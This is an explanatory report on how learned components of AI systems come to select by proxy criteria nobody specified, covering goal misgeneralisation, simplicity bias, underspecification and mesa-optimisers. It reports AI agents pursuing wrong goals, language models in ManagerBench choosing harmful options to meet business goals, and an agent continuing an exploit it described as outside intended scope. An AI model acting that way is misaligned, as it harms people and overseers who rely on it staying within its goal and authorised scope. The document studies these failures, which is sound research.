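# How learned components of AI systems come to use proxy criteria nobody specified

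## What it means to use a criterion that nobody specified

A learned component of an AI system is a part whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Companies and public bodies use such components to select loan applicants to refuse, suppliers to buy from, or computers to probe for security holes. The designers want the component to select a certain group, the *intended set*, and in training it does so well enough to go into use. But it may be selecting by a simpler property that happened to accompany the intended one in the examples. When the two properties no longer occur together, the component selects people, suppliers or computers that its designers never meant it to select.

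A *learned proxy* is a property that a component uses as a stand-in for the real aim, although no designer wrote it down. The component either acquired it in training or adopted it in the middle of a task. A *specified proxy* is a measurable stand-in that the designers chose and wrote down. For example, a school board that judges teaching by exam results is using a specified proxy, and anyone who objects can point to the written rule.

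### Models, agents and their parts

Developers *train* a model by running it on examples while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce its mistakes. The examples are the *training data*, and the *objective* is the measure of error or success that the algorithm optimises. A *language model* is a model trained on large amounts of text so that it can generate, translate or summarise text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report* that a model learns the patterns it uses, and nobody codes them by hand. In an image model, for example, the early layers may come to respond to edges and the deeper ones to faces, though no engineer wrote a rule for either. Nearly every criterion inside such a model arises this way and most work well enough, so an unwritten criterion is not a malfunction.

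An *agent* is a system, today usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal with little or no human oversight. It uses tools, for example to create files, act on websites or delegate work to other agents. An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task among other agents. A *subagent* carries out one part of the task and usually sees only that part. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built its research system this way, with a lead agent coordinating specialised subagents that work in parallel.

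A "component" is often a whole model inside a larger system. ChatGPT joins several models to a chat interface and web access, and a product may also contain a filter used only to block harmful text. Engineers can take such a model out and test it alone. A component can also be a computation inside one model, with no file of its own and no marked boundary. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a lending model in which some part changes the evaluation according to the applicant's protected status. Nobody built that part, and finding it is a research problem.

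The component may also be a subagent, whose criterion depends on both its training and the brief it receives. The DeepMind paper warns that a system working on a deeply nested subproblem may lack the goals and constraints of the overall task. A subagent that lacks them will use some other criterion in their place, and another subagent with a slightly different brief may use a different one.

### Target profiles and intended target sets

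The debate about autonomous weapons has a plain vocabulary for the gap between what designers want and what a device selects. In August 2019, Article 36, a British non-profit that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, published a discussion paper on the subject by Richard Moyes. In Moyes's account, a person using a gun or an artillery shell decides that force should land at a certain place and time. A landmine or an acoustic torpedo instead strikes whatever produces a certain pattern of sensor data, and nobody chooses the moment or the exact spot. Moyes calls the conditions that trigger such a weapon its *target profile*.

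His diagram has two overlapping circles. One holds the things someone intends to target, and the other holds the things that match the profile. Treaty law defines an anti-personnel mine by its purpose, which is to explode when a person is present or touches it. But a pressure plate cannot detect a person. In a common design, the plate sits on a spring and the mine fires when more than 10 kg presses on it. The *selected set*, everything that meets the criterion actually in use, therefore includes soldiers, but also farmers, cattle and cars. An anti-vehicle mine set at 150 kg has a smaller selected set because fewer things press that hard.

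The two circles can differ in two ways. Some cases are *wrongly included* because they meet the criterion but lie outside the intended set, like the farmer. Others are *wrongly missed* because they belong to the intended set but fail the criterion. Acting against wrongly included cases is *unintended targeting*. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Moyes observes that a very narrow profile will miss real targets whose sensor data do not match precisely, while a crude one will include more bystanders. For example, raising the 10 kg mine's threshold to 150 kg would prevent sheep from setting it off, but most soldiers would no longer set it off either.

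How much harm a profile does depends on where someone uses it. Moyes imagines a commander who wants to hit armoured vehicles with a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. Suppose nine of every ten running engines in a stretch of desert belong to tanks. A shot that is equally likely to hit any of them hits a tank nine times in ten. In a town where the proportions are reversed, the same weapon hits a civilian car nine times in ten. Learned components have the same weakness, since a criterion that does no harm among the training examples can do a great deal in another population. A test on tanks alone is therefore no guide to how the weapon will perform in the town, and Moyes insists that whoever tests such a weapon must find out what else falls within the profile.

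The mine differs from a learned component because an engineer wrote its criterion, more than 10 kg, and anyone can read it. A commander who has never seen the mine go off can work out that a cow will set it off. Moyes pointed out in 2019 that if a learned process recognises the targets, people may be unable to find out which features trigger recognition, and the things that trigger it falsely may not resemble the target in any way a human would notice. He wanted the law to prohibit weapons if nobody can effectively understand the conditions under which they apply force. Whether or not the law should do that, people mostly have to guess a learned component's criterion from the cases it selects, instead of predicting the cases from the criterion as they can with the mine.

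### Four causes of one wrong result

Working backwards from a selected case is hard because several different faults can lead to the same selection. In an invented example, a city is replacing its lead water pipes, and a component uses the property files to pick the houses where a crew should dig. It is meant to pick houses with lead pipes, but the crew digs at number 12 and finds copper.

Perhaps the water department had written the rule "every house built before 1940", and number 12 was built in 1925, but a previous owner had replaced the pipes. The component applied the rule correctly, and the fault lies in the rule itself, a specified proxy that measures the real aim poorly. The same fault occurs when a health programme uses costs as a measure of medical need.

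Perhaps there was no such rule, and the department instead trained a model on the records of past digs, including street photographs. In the districts where those digs took place, the streets with lead pipes also had big old trees, so the model came to select houses by their trees. It selected Number 12 because the house stands under a large plane tree, although builders in that district had always used copper. The trees are a learned proxy for lead. The presence of lead is the *core feature*, the property that makes a house belong to the intended set.

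The mistake could also be a random error. Suppose a language model that reads most files correctly read this one. If it were asked about number 12 thirty times, it would answer "copper" twenty-eight times, and this answer was one of the other two.

In the last version, the component correctly looks for a survey that reports lead and finds one, but a clerk had put the survey of number 21 in the wrong folder. The component therefore acted on false information about the situation. The DeepMind paper describes a similar case, in which an AI system jokes about death to a user but has no information that the user is at a funeral. The paper distinguishes such mistakes from misalignment by where the reason for the bad output lies. Here the reason is the misfiled survey, which is in the outside world, whereas a preference for trees is in the model or its training.

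The department needs a different fix for each of these versions. It should replace the date rule with a better measure, because a model that follows the rule more faithfully will only arrive at number 12 with more certainty. For the trees, it needs new examples in which trees and lead are not correlated, or a model that never sees the photographs. If the error is random, the department can ask several times and take the majority answer, but this would not help in the other versions, where all thirty answers are the same. If the survey was misfiled, the department needs the correct file or a component that can check a doubtful one, and retraining the model would not help.

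In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give some experimental support for varied examples as a remedy. They trained agents to collect apples and avoid monsters in a simple grid world, where shields offered protection. One agent trained only on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

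Greater capability fixes some of these faults and makes others more dangerous. The DeepMind paper attributes mistakes to missing skill or information, so better systems should make fewer of them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why this does not carry over to learned proxies. An agent might plan with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores the predicted results. Better prediction helps the agent make fewer mistakes, but if the scoring is wrong, it also helps the agent reach the wrong result more efficiently.

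Another experiment by Shah and colleagues shows both kinds of failure. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order alongside an expert bot that already knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around every obstacle and kept collecting penalties, although the penalties were among its observations. It scored far below zero, whereas standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. The agent followed the bot because doing so had coincided with visiting the spheres in order during training. The reward had been correct throughout training, so the failure did not come from a poorly specified proxy.

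Shah and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where a system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. Under their definition, the system must be capable of the intended task in the new conditions, which excludes the agent that got stuck. The system need not represent a goal internally or "desire" anything. Its behaviour need only be consistent with some other goal, and several goals may fit. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likens this to classifiers that rely on unreliable features, which is why this report uses one term, learned proxy, for both the pipe model and the sphere-following agent.

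### Why the outcome does not settle the cause

The copper pipe at number 12 is consistent with all four explanations. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that harm alone cannot establish misalignment, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. He adds that if nobody fixes the intention beforehand, almost any bad result can later pass as "unintended". He compares this with negligence law, which judges an act by what was knowable at the time. Similarly, unless the department recorded its intended set of houses in advance, "wrongly included" has no settled meaning. Good outcomes are no better as evidence, since the tree-spotting model would find lead at house after house in the old districts.

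Repetition can isolate random error. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same question to a model at least thirty times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The study's measure, *error-incoherence*, is variance divided by total error. At 0 the model errs in the same way every time, and at 1 its errors have no consistent direction. Across multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety questions, error-incoherence grew as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The frontier models in the study date from 2025, and the proportions may differ in newer ones. Even so, the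 finding is a reason not to assume that a hidden criterion explains every odd choice a long-running agent makes. The method also can't distinguish between a bad rule, a learned proxy and a misfiled survey, because all three produce consistent errors and so count as bias.

Researchers can learn more by looking at what the system understood. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) examines the written reasoning of computer-using agents to see whether they intended the harm or caused it by mistake while pursuing a harmless goal. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its grading instructions for a scenario where an override code stops the rescue of a dying person. An AI that uses the code knowing this counts as harmful, but one that thinks the code confirms the emergency call does not, even though the person dies in both cases. Written reasoning helps only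 to the extent that it reflects what produced the action. The DeepMind paper allows that some factors may be detectable in a language model's internal activity even though the model cannot put them into words.

*ManagerBench* (2025) tested whether language models recognise the harm in the options they choose. Many of the models chose harmful options to reach a business goal. The researchers then had the models rate the harm on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant that the option favouring the goal was much more harmful than the alternative and 4 was neutral. In scenarios of harm to people, humans averaged 2.14 and the models between 1.07 and 2.99. The models could therefore recognise the harm when asked, so ignorance of it is a poor explanation of their choices. Ignorance of *scope*, the set of systems, people and actions that a task authorises, can be an equally poor explanation. Großmann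 quotes an agent from the 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face that described the exploit as "outside intended scope" and continued with it. Neither finding shows which criterion determined the choice.

The four cases are also harder to separate in practice than at number 12. A model trained to reproduce the 1940 rule could learn to use trees as a stand-in for the date, and it would then be using a learned proxy for a specified one. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that a wrong goal often makes a system perform badly in general, so that it looks merely incompetent. The review adds that nobody could yet show conclusively that the systems in published examples of goal misgeneralisation had learned a goal.

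## How training settles on a simple criterion

A training algorithm reduces the *loss*, a measure of error that falls as the model's outputs get closer to the *labels*, the right answers attached to the examples. For a given set of labels, the loss depends only on the outputs. Suppose that in the city's records of past digs, every house with lead pipes stands under an old tree and no other house does. A model that detects lead and a model that detects old trees would then give the same outputs and have the same loss. The model learns whichever criterion the algorithm reaches more easily.

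Engineers usually test a trained model on *held-out* examples, which they kept back from training. This catches a model that has only memorised its training examples, but not the tree model, because the held-out records come from the same districts and the trees are there too.

### When the proxy predicts better than the core feature

The loss can even be lower when the model uses the proxy. In an invented example, the model's only direct evidence of lead is a survey report. Surveyors make mistakes, so the report disagrees with the true label for 300 of 10,000 training houses, while the trees disagree with it for only 200. Training reduces mistakes, so it pushes the model to rely on the trees rather than the survey.

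Using both kinds of evidence would not help. If their errors are independent, the trees and the survey give different answers for 488 of the 10,000 houses. The trees give the correct answer for 294 of these and the survey for the other 194. The best rule is therefore to go by the trees whenever the two differ, so the survey never changes a decision.

Now the city uses the model in newer districts, where the trees match the label in only 60% of cases. The model's error rises from 2% to 40%, while the survey would still have been wrong only 3% of the time. Ten times as many records from the old districts would not have prevented this, because the trees would still have matched the label in 98% of them and the survey in 97%. But adding 104 houses where the trees did not match the label would have been enough for training to favor the survey. Relying on the trees would then have produced 304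 errors, and relying on the survey about 303.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of case a structural failure and gives a medical example. A network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The ink can predict cancer better than anything visible in the skin, because a doctor may know things about the patient that the photograph does not show. But a clinic that uses the network to help make a diagnosis will give it photographs without ink.

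### When both criteria fit perfectly

A model can also come to rely on the proxy when the proxy is no more accurate than the core feature. Logistic regression, one of the simplest learning methods, shows how. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score *s*. A positive score means "lead" and a negative one means "copper". The label *y* is +1 or −1, the core feature x₁ equals *y*, and the proxy x₂ equals 3*y*. Either feature alone would classify every example correctly, and they differ only in that the proxy is three times as large in magnitude.

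score: s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

loss on one example: ln(1 + e^(−ys))

The algorithm is *gradient descent*, which moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the weight's effect on the loss. For a step of size η, this gives

change in wᵢ = η · y · xᵢ / (1 + e^(ys))

Both weights start at zero, so the score is zero and the denominator is 2. After one step, w₁ is η/2 and w₂ is 3η/2. The model then multiplies these weights by the features again to get the score, so the core feature contributes ηy/2 and the proxy contributes 9ηy/2, nine times as much. For a house with lead where the core feature is +1 but the proxy is −3, the score is η/2 − 9η/2 = −4η, and the answer is "copper". The answer follows the proxy whenever the two features conflict.

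More training does not correct this. In every training example the proxy is exactly three times the core feature, so every later step also changes the weights in the ratio 1 to 3. The steps get smaller as the score grows, because the model already gets every training example right and is becoming more confident. The weights (1, 3) and the weights (10, 0), which use only the core feature, both give a score of 10*y* on every training example and therefore the same loss. Moving from the first pair to the second would not reduce the loss, so training never moves the weights that way.

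An engineer might rescale the features so that both are the same size. The weights would then be equal and the score would be zero when the features conflict, which removes the preference for the proxy without creating one for the core feature. Training examples in which the features conflict can create that preference. If the proxy had the wrong sign in 2% of the training cases, the first training step would still favour it, but the model would then get those cases wrong. Their loss would stay high and keep changing the weights until the core feature outweighed the proxy. Logistic regression eventually reaches that point, but a large neural network might not, because it can memorise the exceptions instead.

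### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues studied this second situation in models of practical size. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data. Their simplest illustration is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Values of β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2, and so do β = 0.45 and D = 4, so both pairs fit the early case counts equally well. Yet by the standard formula for such epidemics, about 30% of the population would be infected at the peak with the first pair and about 12% with the second.

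Training data alone does not seem to determine which proxy a model uses, because models trained in the same way can have different defects. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model many times and changed only the *random seed*, which fixes chance choices such as the starting weights. Fifty copies of a standard image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. In most of the tests on altered photographs, a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones.

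The researchers also trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. On the held-out test, every version's ratings had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then checked whether the models rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some versions and only 0.3 in others. The versions had learned to use gender to very different degrees, and this difference did not show up in the held-out test.

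Medical models showed the same pattern. Ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. In genetics, the researchers built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, each using a different selection from groups of closely correlated gene variants. All did about equally well on British participants in a large health database, but their performance on those participants was only weakly correlated with their performance on the others (a rank correlation of 0.135).

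The study is from 2020 and its models are small by current standards, but one comparison in it suggests that scale helps somewhat. A larger image model with far more pretraining varied less on pixelated photographs, though its variation of 0.8 points was still several times its variation on ordinary ones. The seed experiments also show that training does not always find the single easiest criterion, because if it did, every copy would have found the same one. Chance appears to have more influence when several criteria are about equally easy.

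### Simplicity bias

Researchers use the term *simplicity bias* for the tendency of training to find simple criteria before complex ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) set out to measure its strength in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. (Harshay Shah, the lead author, is not the Rohin Shah who led the work on monsters and spheres.) They begin with the example of telling white swans from bears. A classifier that uses colour needs only one threshold between light and dark, and it fails only on polar bears. A classifier that uses shape would get nearly all the animals right, but it needs a much more complicated boundary.

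They defined a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes as well as that feature allows. They then built artificial data with two classes and 50 features. A single threshold on one feature separated the classes. In each of the other features, the classes alternated in five bands, so a model needed four thresholds. Each feature alone was enough for perfect accuracy.

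After training several kinds of network, the researchers shuffled features among the examples to see which ones the networks used. They measured performance by AUC, which is 1.0 when a model ranks the classes perfectly and 0.5 when it does no better than chance. Shuffling the simple feature brought the AUC down to 0.5. Shuffling all the complex features at once left it at 1.0, so the networks had not used them. This was true even with 249 complex features and one simple one. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

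The result was similar for images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with a zero always paired with a car and a one with a truck. Four widely used image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

In one experiment, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while each complex feature was always right. The proxy was therefore the worse predictor, the reverse of the tree and survey example. Even after a search over training settings, the networks relied on the simple feature alone and reached about 95% accuracy on new data. Their accuracy on the training data was between 98.4% and 99.9%, presumably because they had memorised most of the cases where the simple feature failed. That would have left very little loss to push them towards the complex features.

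Shah, Tamuly and colleagues also proved a version of this for a small network with one hidden layer. With *d* inputs, the weights on the simple feature grow to roughly √d times those on the complex one, which hardly move from their starting values. The proof applies to a very particular data set, and they only conjecture that the bias is as extreme in ordinary data, where features do not come in separate columns. Morwani, Batra and colleagues took up that problem in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023). They point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because nobody had a general definition of a feature, and they rigorously define the bias for networks of this kind.

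Simplicity bias can cause harm even without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can produce unequal performance between groups with equal numbers of training examples, simply because one group is more complex for the model to learn.

### The chest X-ray classifiers

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported AI systems that could detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined such systems using methods that show which parts of an image influence the output. The systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease in the lungs, and they failed in new hospitals. The paper attributes this to the way the teams had gathered their data, which it calls a nearly ideal scenario for learning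 shortcuts. If the positive images come from one source and the negative ones from another, a system can separate the sick from the healthy using anything that distinguishes the sources, such as a label in the corner.

Testing a model at another hospital may not reveal the problem, as DeGrave and colleagues warn. The second hospital may have the same habits, for example if both use a portable machine for their sickest patients. A model that recognises the machine would do well at both.

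Later work located some of these shortcuts in the data themselves. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detective" models that each recognise just one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If a detective for sharpness can separate the COVID cases from the others, a model could use sharpness as a proxy. Sharpness and contrast were both available as proxies in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but the detectives found neither shortcut in three collections curated by medical professionals. This supports the view that the shortcuts came from how people had assembled the images, although the method finds only shortcuts for which someone has trained a detective.

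### Agents that went to the wrong place

An agent can learn a proxy for its goal in much the same way. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and the algorithm makes those that lead to reward more likely. The experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* made the problem well known. The most famous one used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The game keeps generating new levels, but during training the researchers always put the coin at the right-hand end. When they later put it in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, as skilfully as before.

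"Go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in training, and "go right" appears to have been easier to learn. Further experiments favoured "go right" over "find the wall at the end", which would also fit the behaviour. The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behaviour.

In a maze, an agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In another version, an agent rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had determined whether colour or shape should count, and its preference for colour came from the network and the algorithm.

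In the last experiment, an agent received a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went for all the keys before it opened the remaining chests. The researchers expect that a learned proxy will often be *denser* than the real goal, meaning that the agent gets more frequent chances to achieve it. Collecting keys on the way to a chest is one such proxy.

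A proxy can also come from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to the model's weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluated expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknown values, which the computer asked for before answering. When the researchers asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked what 6 was. This behaviour fitted the rule "ask at least one question, then answer", which was consistent with all ten samples.

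An agent can also change the conditions itself as it becomes more capable. In another of their experiments, an agent received rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became competent, it cut down nearly the whole forest and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave enough trees standing.

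### A formal definition

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines goal misgeneralisation in a way that makes these cases easier to analyse. The definition uses the training objective U, a rival objective Ũ, and the set S of conditions that occur in training. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions.

- The training environment is *ambiguous* between U and Ũ if, under every condition in S, the best policies for U are also the best policies for Ũ.
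- Ũ *substantially diverges* from U if there is some possible condition under which every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly by U.
- An agent *goal misgeneralises* if it is optimal for U under all conditions in S, but under new conditions it is optimal for Ũ and does very badly by U.

In CoinRun, U is reaching the coin and Ũ is reaching the right-hand end of the level. The environment is ambiguous between the two objectives as long as the coin is always at that end, but they lead to different behavior once the coin is placed elsewhere.

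The ambiguity lemma concerns a training method that may return any agent that is optimal in training. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the method may return an agent that goal misgeneralises. This is because an agent that pursues U under the training conditions and Ũ elsewhere is optimal in training, so the method may return it.

The lemma, which the paper labels "Impossibility", rules out a guarantee but does not establish how likely the bad agent is. The simplicity experiments show that real training favours some agents over others that do equally well, and such a bias could favour the intended goal as easily as a proxy. The lemma does imply that correct rewards are not enough, and that something besides the agent's behaviour in training has to determine which goal it learns. Friedl and colleagues extend the result to feedback from an evaluator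 who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a problem that belongs with learned graders.

Ambiguity in the formal sense is sufficient for the risk of misgeneralisation but not necessary. In the grid world with monsters and shields, the agent got rewards for apples and never for shields. The rewards therefore distinguished the two goals, so the environment was not formally ambiguous, but the agent misgeneralised anyway. This can happen because training stops when performance is good, which may be well before it is optimal.

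### Components that search for ways to meet an objective

None of these experiments shows whether the agent contains anything like a goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered what would follow if a component did. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in without searching for anything, so it is not an optimiser, though its designer was. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for good weights. If it produces a model that is itself an optimiser, that model is a *mesa-optimiser* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective inside it is the *mesa-objective*. They argue from several premises that such a model may pursue a proxy.

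**Training will sometimes produce optimisers.** The main reason is variety. Suppose a task has N kinds of situation, each needing a different policy, and that training has a total effort P to spend. It can spend some of this, f(x), on building a component that performs an amount x of search whenever it runs. The rest goes into preparing fixed responses and has to cover all N situations. The effort that benefits each situation is then

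(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose training has a fixed amount of optimisation, P, and uses f(x) of it to produce a component that does an amount x of search in each situation. The rest is divided evenly among N kinds of situation, so the total optimisation for each is (P − f(x))/N + x. Let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 10x. With 5 kinds of situation, the total is 200 − x, so no search is best. With 50 kinds, it is 20 + 0.8x, so more search is always better. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications. They add that a general search procedure can be a much shorter program than a long list of responses, so a bias towards simplicity may favour it.

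**Nobody sets the mesa-objective directly.** The programmers choose the objective for training, and the algorithm keeps whatever produces good outputs.

**Several mesa-objectives produce the same outputs.** If pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the agent's reward depends on the lamp, then an agent that wants light and one that wants to press buttons will behave identically. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, so training contains the information needed to tell the two objectives apart. But the algorithm selects agents by their behaviour, which is the same for both objectives.

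The real objective has many possible proxies, so some are likely to be simpler than the objective. Pursuing a proxy also takes less reasoning. A child who avoids stubbing its toe because it hurts doesn't have to infer that an injury might slightly reduce its number of descendants. A component that pursues the real objective may need everything that a proxy-pursuing one needs, plus a model of how the proxy leads to the objective. An algorithm that improves weights in small steps may therefore arrive at the proxy first.

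**A mesa-optimiser keeps pursuing its own objective when conditions change.** Once training has finished, its outputs no longer depend on the training objective. If pursuing its proxy objective no longer serves the training objective, it will still use its full search ability to pursue the proxy.

The paper uses cleaning robots to distinguish several forms of this mismatch, which it calls *pseudo-alignment*. The most important is *proxy alignment*, which can arise from different causal links between the proxy and the real objective. In *side-effect alignment*, pursuing the proxy also achieves the real objective in training. For example, a robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible does well in training because sweeping cleans the floors, but if it gets the chance it will scatter the dust and sweep again. In *instrumental alignment*, achieving the real objective is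 a way to pursue the proxy. A robot whose objective is to collect as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner will clean the floor in training because that is the easiest way to get dust, but later it may get dust more easily from the soil in a potted plant. More generally, another factor may promote both the proxy and the real objective in training.

In *approximate alignment*, the component has nearly the right objective but cannot represent it exactly. In *suboptimality alignment*, the component behaves well only because it makes a mistake. For example, a robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of matter in existence may clean a room because it falsely believes that this destroys the dirt. It will stop cleaning if it learns otherwise.

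### Do networks have objectives at all?

The first premise is the weakest. Many networks may have no internal objective and just follow *heuristics*, fixed responses that worked in training. Hubinger and his co-authors concede that image classifiers are in general not optimisers. They also think that when developers spend far more computation on training a model than on running it, the usual result is "a network of highly-tuned heuristics". That imbalance is less typical than it was in 2019, because some language models now reason at length before they answer, but long reasoning does not prove that a model is conducting a search guided by a fixed objective.

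The objection weakens the prediction about severity, because a network of heuristics will probably become less effective as conditions get stranger, while an optimiser could find new ways to achieve its proxy that nobody saw in training. But the objection doesn't make learned proxies less likely. The logistic regression in the worked example has two weights and no goals, and it still follows the proxy in every conflict.

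Behaviour in training doesn't reveal whether a component is an optimiser or a collection of heuristics. The two can produce the same results on every training example and then behave very differently elsewhere. Hubinger made this point in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, and concluded that researchers have to ask what sort of internal structure a training method favours.

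In a comment on *The Inner Alignment Problem* (evhub, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Rohin Shah suggested that whatever makes a model more likely to learn heuristics should make mesa-optimisers rarer, but should also make any that do arise more likely to have a proxy objective. Hubinger, who posts as evhub, agreed with this as a general pattern, with exceptions. Evidence that a network relies on shortcuts is therefore some evidence against a mesa-optimiser, but it gives no reassurance about what a mesa-optimiser would pursue if there were one.

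### What varied training data can fix

The bias towards simple criteria is also a leading explanation of why neural networks work on new cases at all, so removing it could make them fail on those cases. A large network can fit even randomly assigned labels, so fitting the training data does not ensure that it will be right about new examples. Something has to favour the regular pattern over the countless irregular ones that also fit, and many researchers think it is this preference for simplicity, a version of Occam's razor.

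As this reply implies, training should have some bias towards simplicity, because it helps to separate real patterns from noise. But this does not show that the simplest criterion is the right one. The trees in the old districts were a real pattern too, and the bias cannot favour patterns that will continue elsewhere. In the experiment with the 95% feature, the bias reduced accuracy even on data of the same kind as the training data.

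Correcting the criterion doesn't always make the model worse at its original task. D'Amour and colleagues point out that where training is underspecified, there may be a model with the intended criterion that does just as well on held-out data. In the structural case, the correction does raise the error rate on the original task. The city would have to accept 3% errors instead of 2% in the old districts to avoid 40% in the new ones.

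The most direct remedy is to add training examples where the proxy fails, so that the simplest criterion that still fits is closer to the intended one. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often the agent ran past it, and higher proportions reduced this further. In the maze experiment, the proxy was harder to remove. As the researchers gradually enlarged the region around the upper right corner where the cheese could appear, the agent became better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it continued to use the location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

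The variety has to be of the right kind. CoinRun already generated endless new levels with different obstacles and enemies, and the agent learned to handle them all without learning to look for the coin. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding more X-rays does not necessarily prevent shortcuts, but collecting less biased and more accurately annotated ones can reduce them. In the simplicity experiments, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tried two other standard remedies: combining several independently trained networks, and *adversarial training*, which exposes a network to inputs altered to mislead it. Both helped somewhat, but the networks still ignored every complex feature.

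Rare counterexamples can also have too little effect on the average reward to correct a proxy. *Domain randomisation* trains an agent on randomly varied environments and maximises its average reward. If one level in 10,000 separates the coin from the end of the level, an agent that always runs to the end loses no more than about a ten-thousandth of the possible reward, and training may stop before correcting it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a different objective. An agent's *regret* in an environment is the most reward it could have got there minus the reward it got. *Minimax* training aims to minimise the largest expected regret, so a level where the agent misses the coin counts in full, however rare it is.

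The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In grid-world experiments, domain randomisation produced agents with the wrong goal. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, but they did not always find the minimax solution. The approach also requires at least one training environment where the goals diverge. A game designer can create one by moving the coin, but a hospital would need someone to suspect what the shortcut is and then find patients whose X-rays lack it.

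Continued training after release does not remove the difficulty either. Hubinger observed in the AXRP interview that each new case is a small deployment, because the model has to act on it before anyone can correct the result. If mistakes are visible and do little harm, corrections can accumulate until the proxy no longer fits the training data. In the city's case, each mistake would mean one unnecessary hole in a street and would add a new training example.

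## An exact test for proxy use inside a component

Some trained components, such as *decision trees*, are simple enough to read. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a case, and an auditor can follow the answers down to the decision. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use exactly for components like this. A program uses a proxy for an attribute, such as race, if one of its *intermediate computations* is strongly associated with the attribute and influences the output. An intermediate computation is any step on the way to the output, such as the answer to one of the tree's questions.

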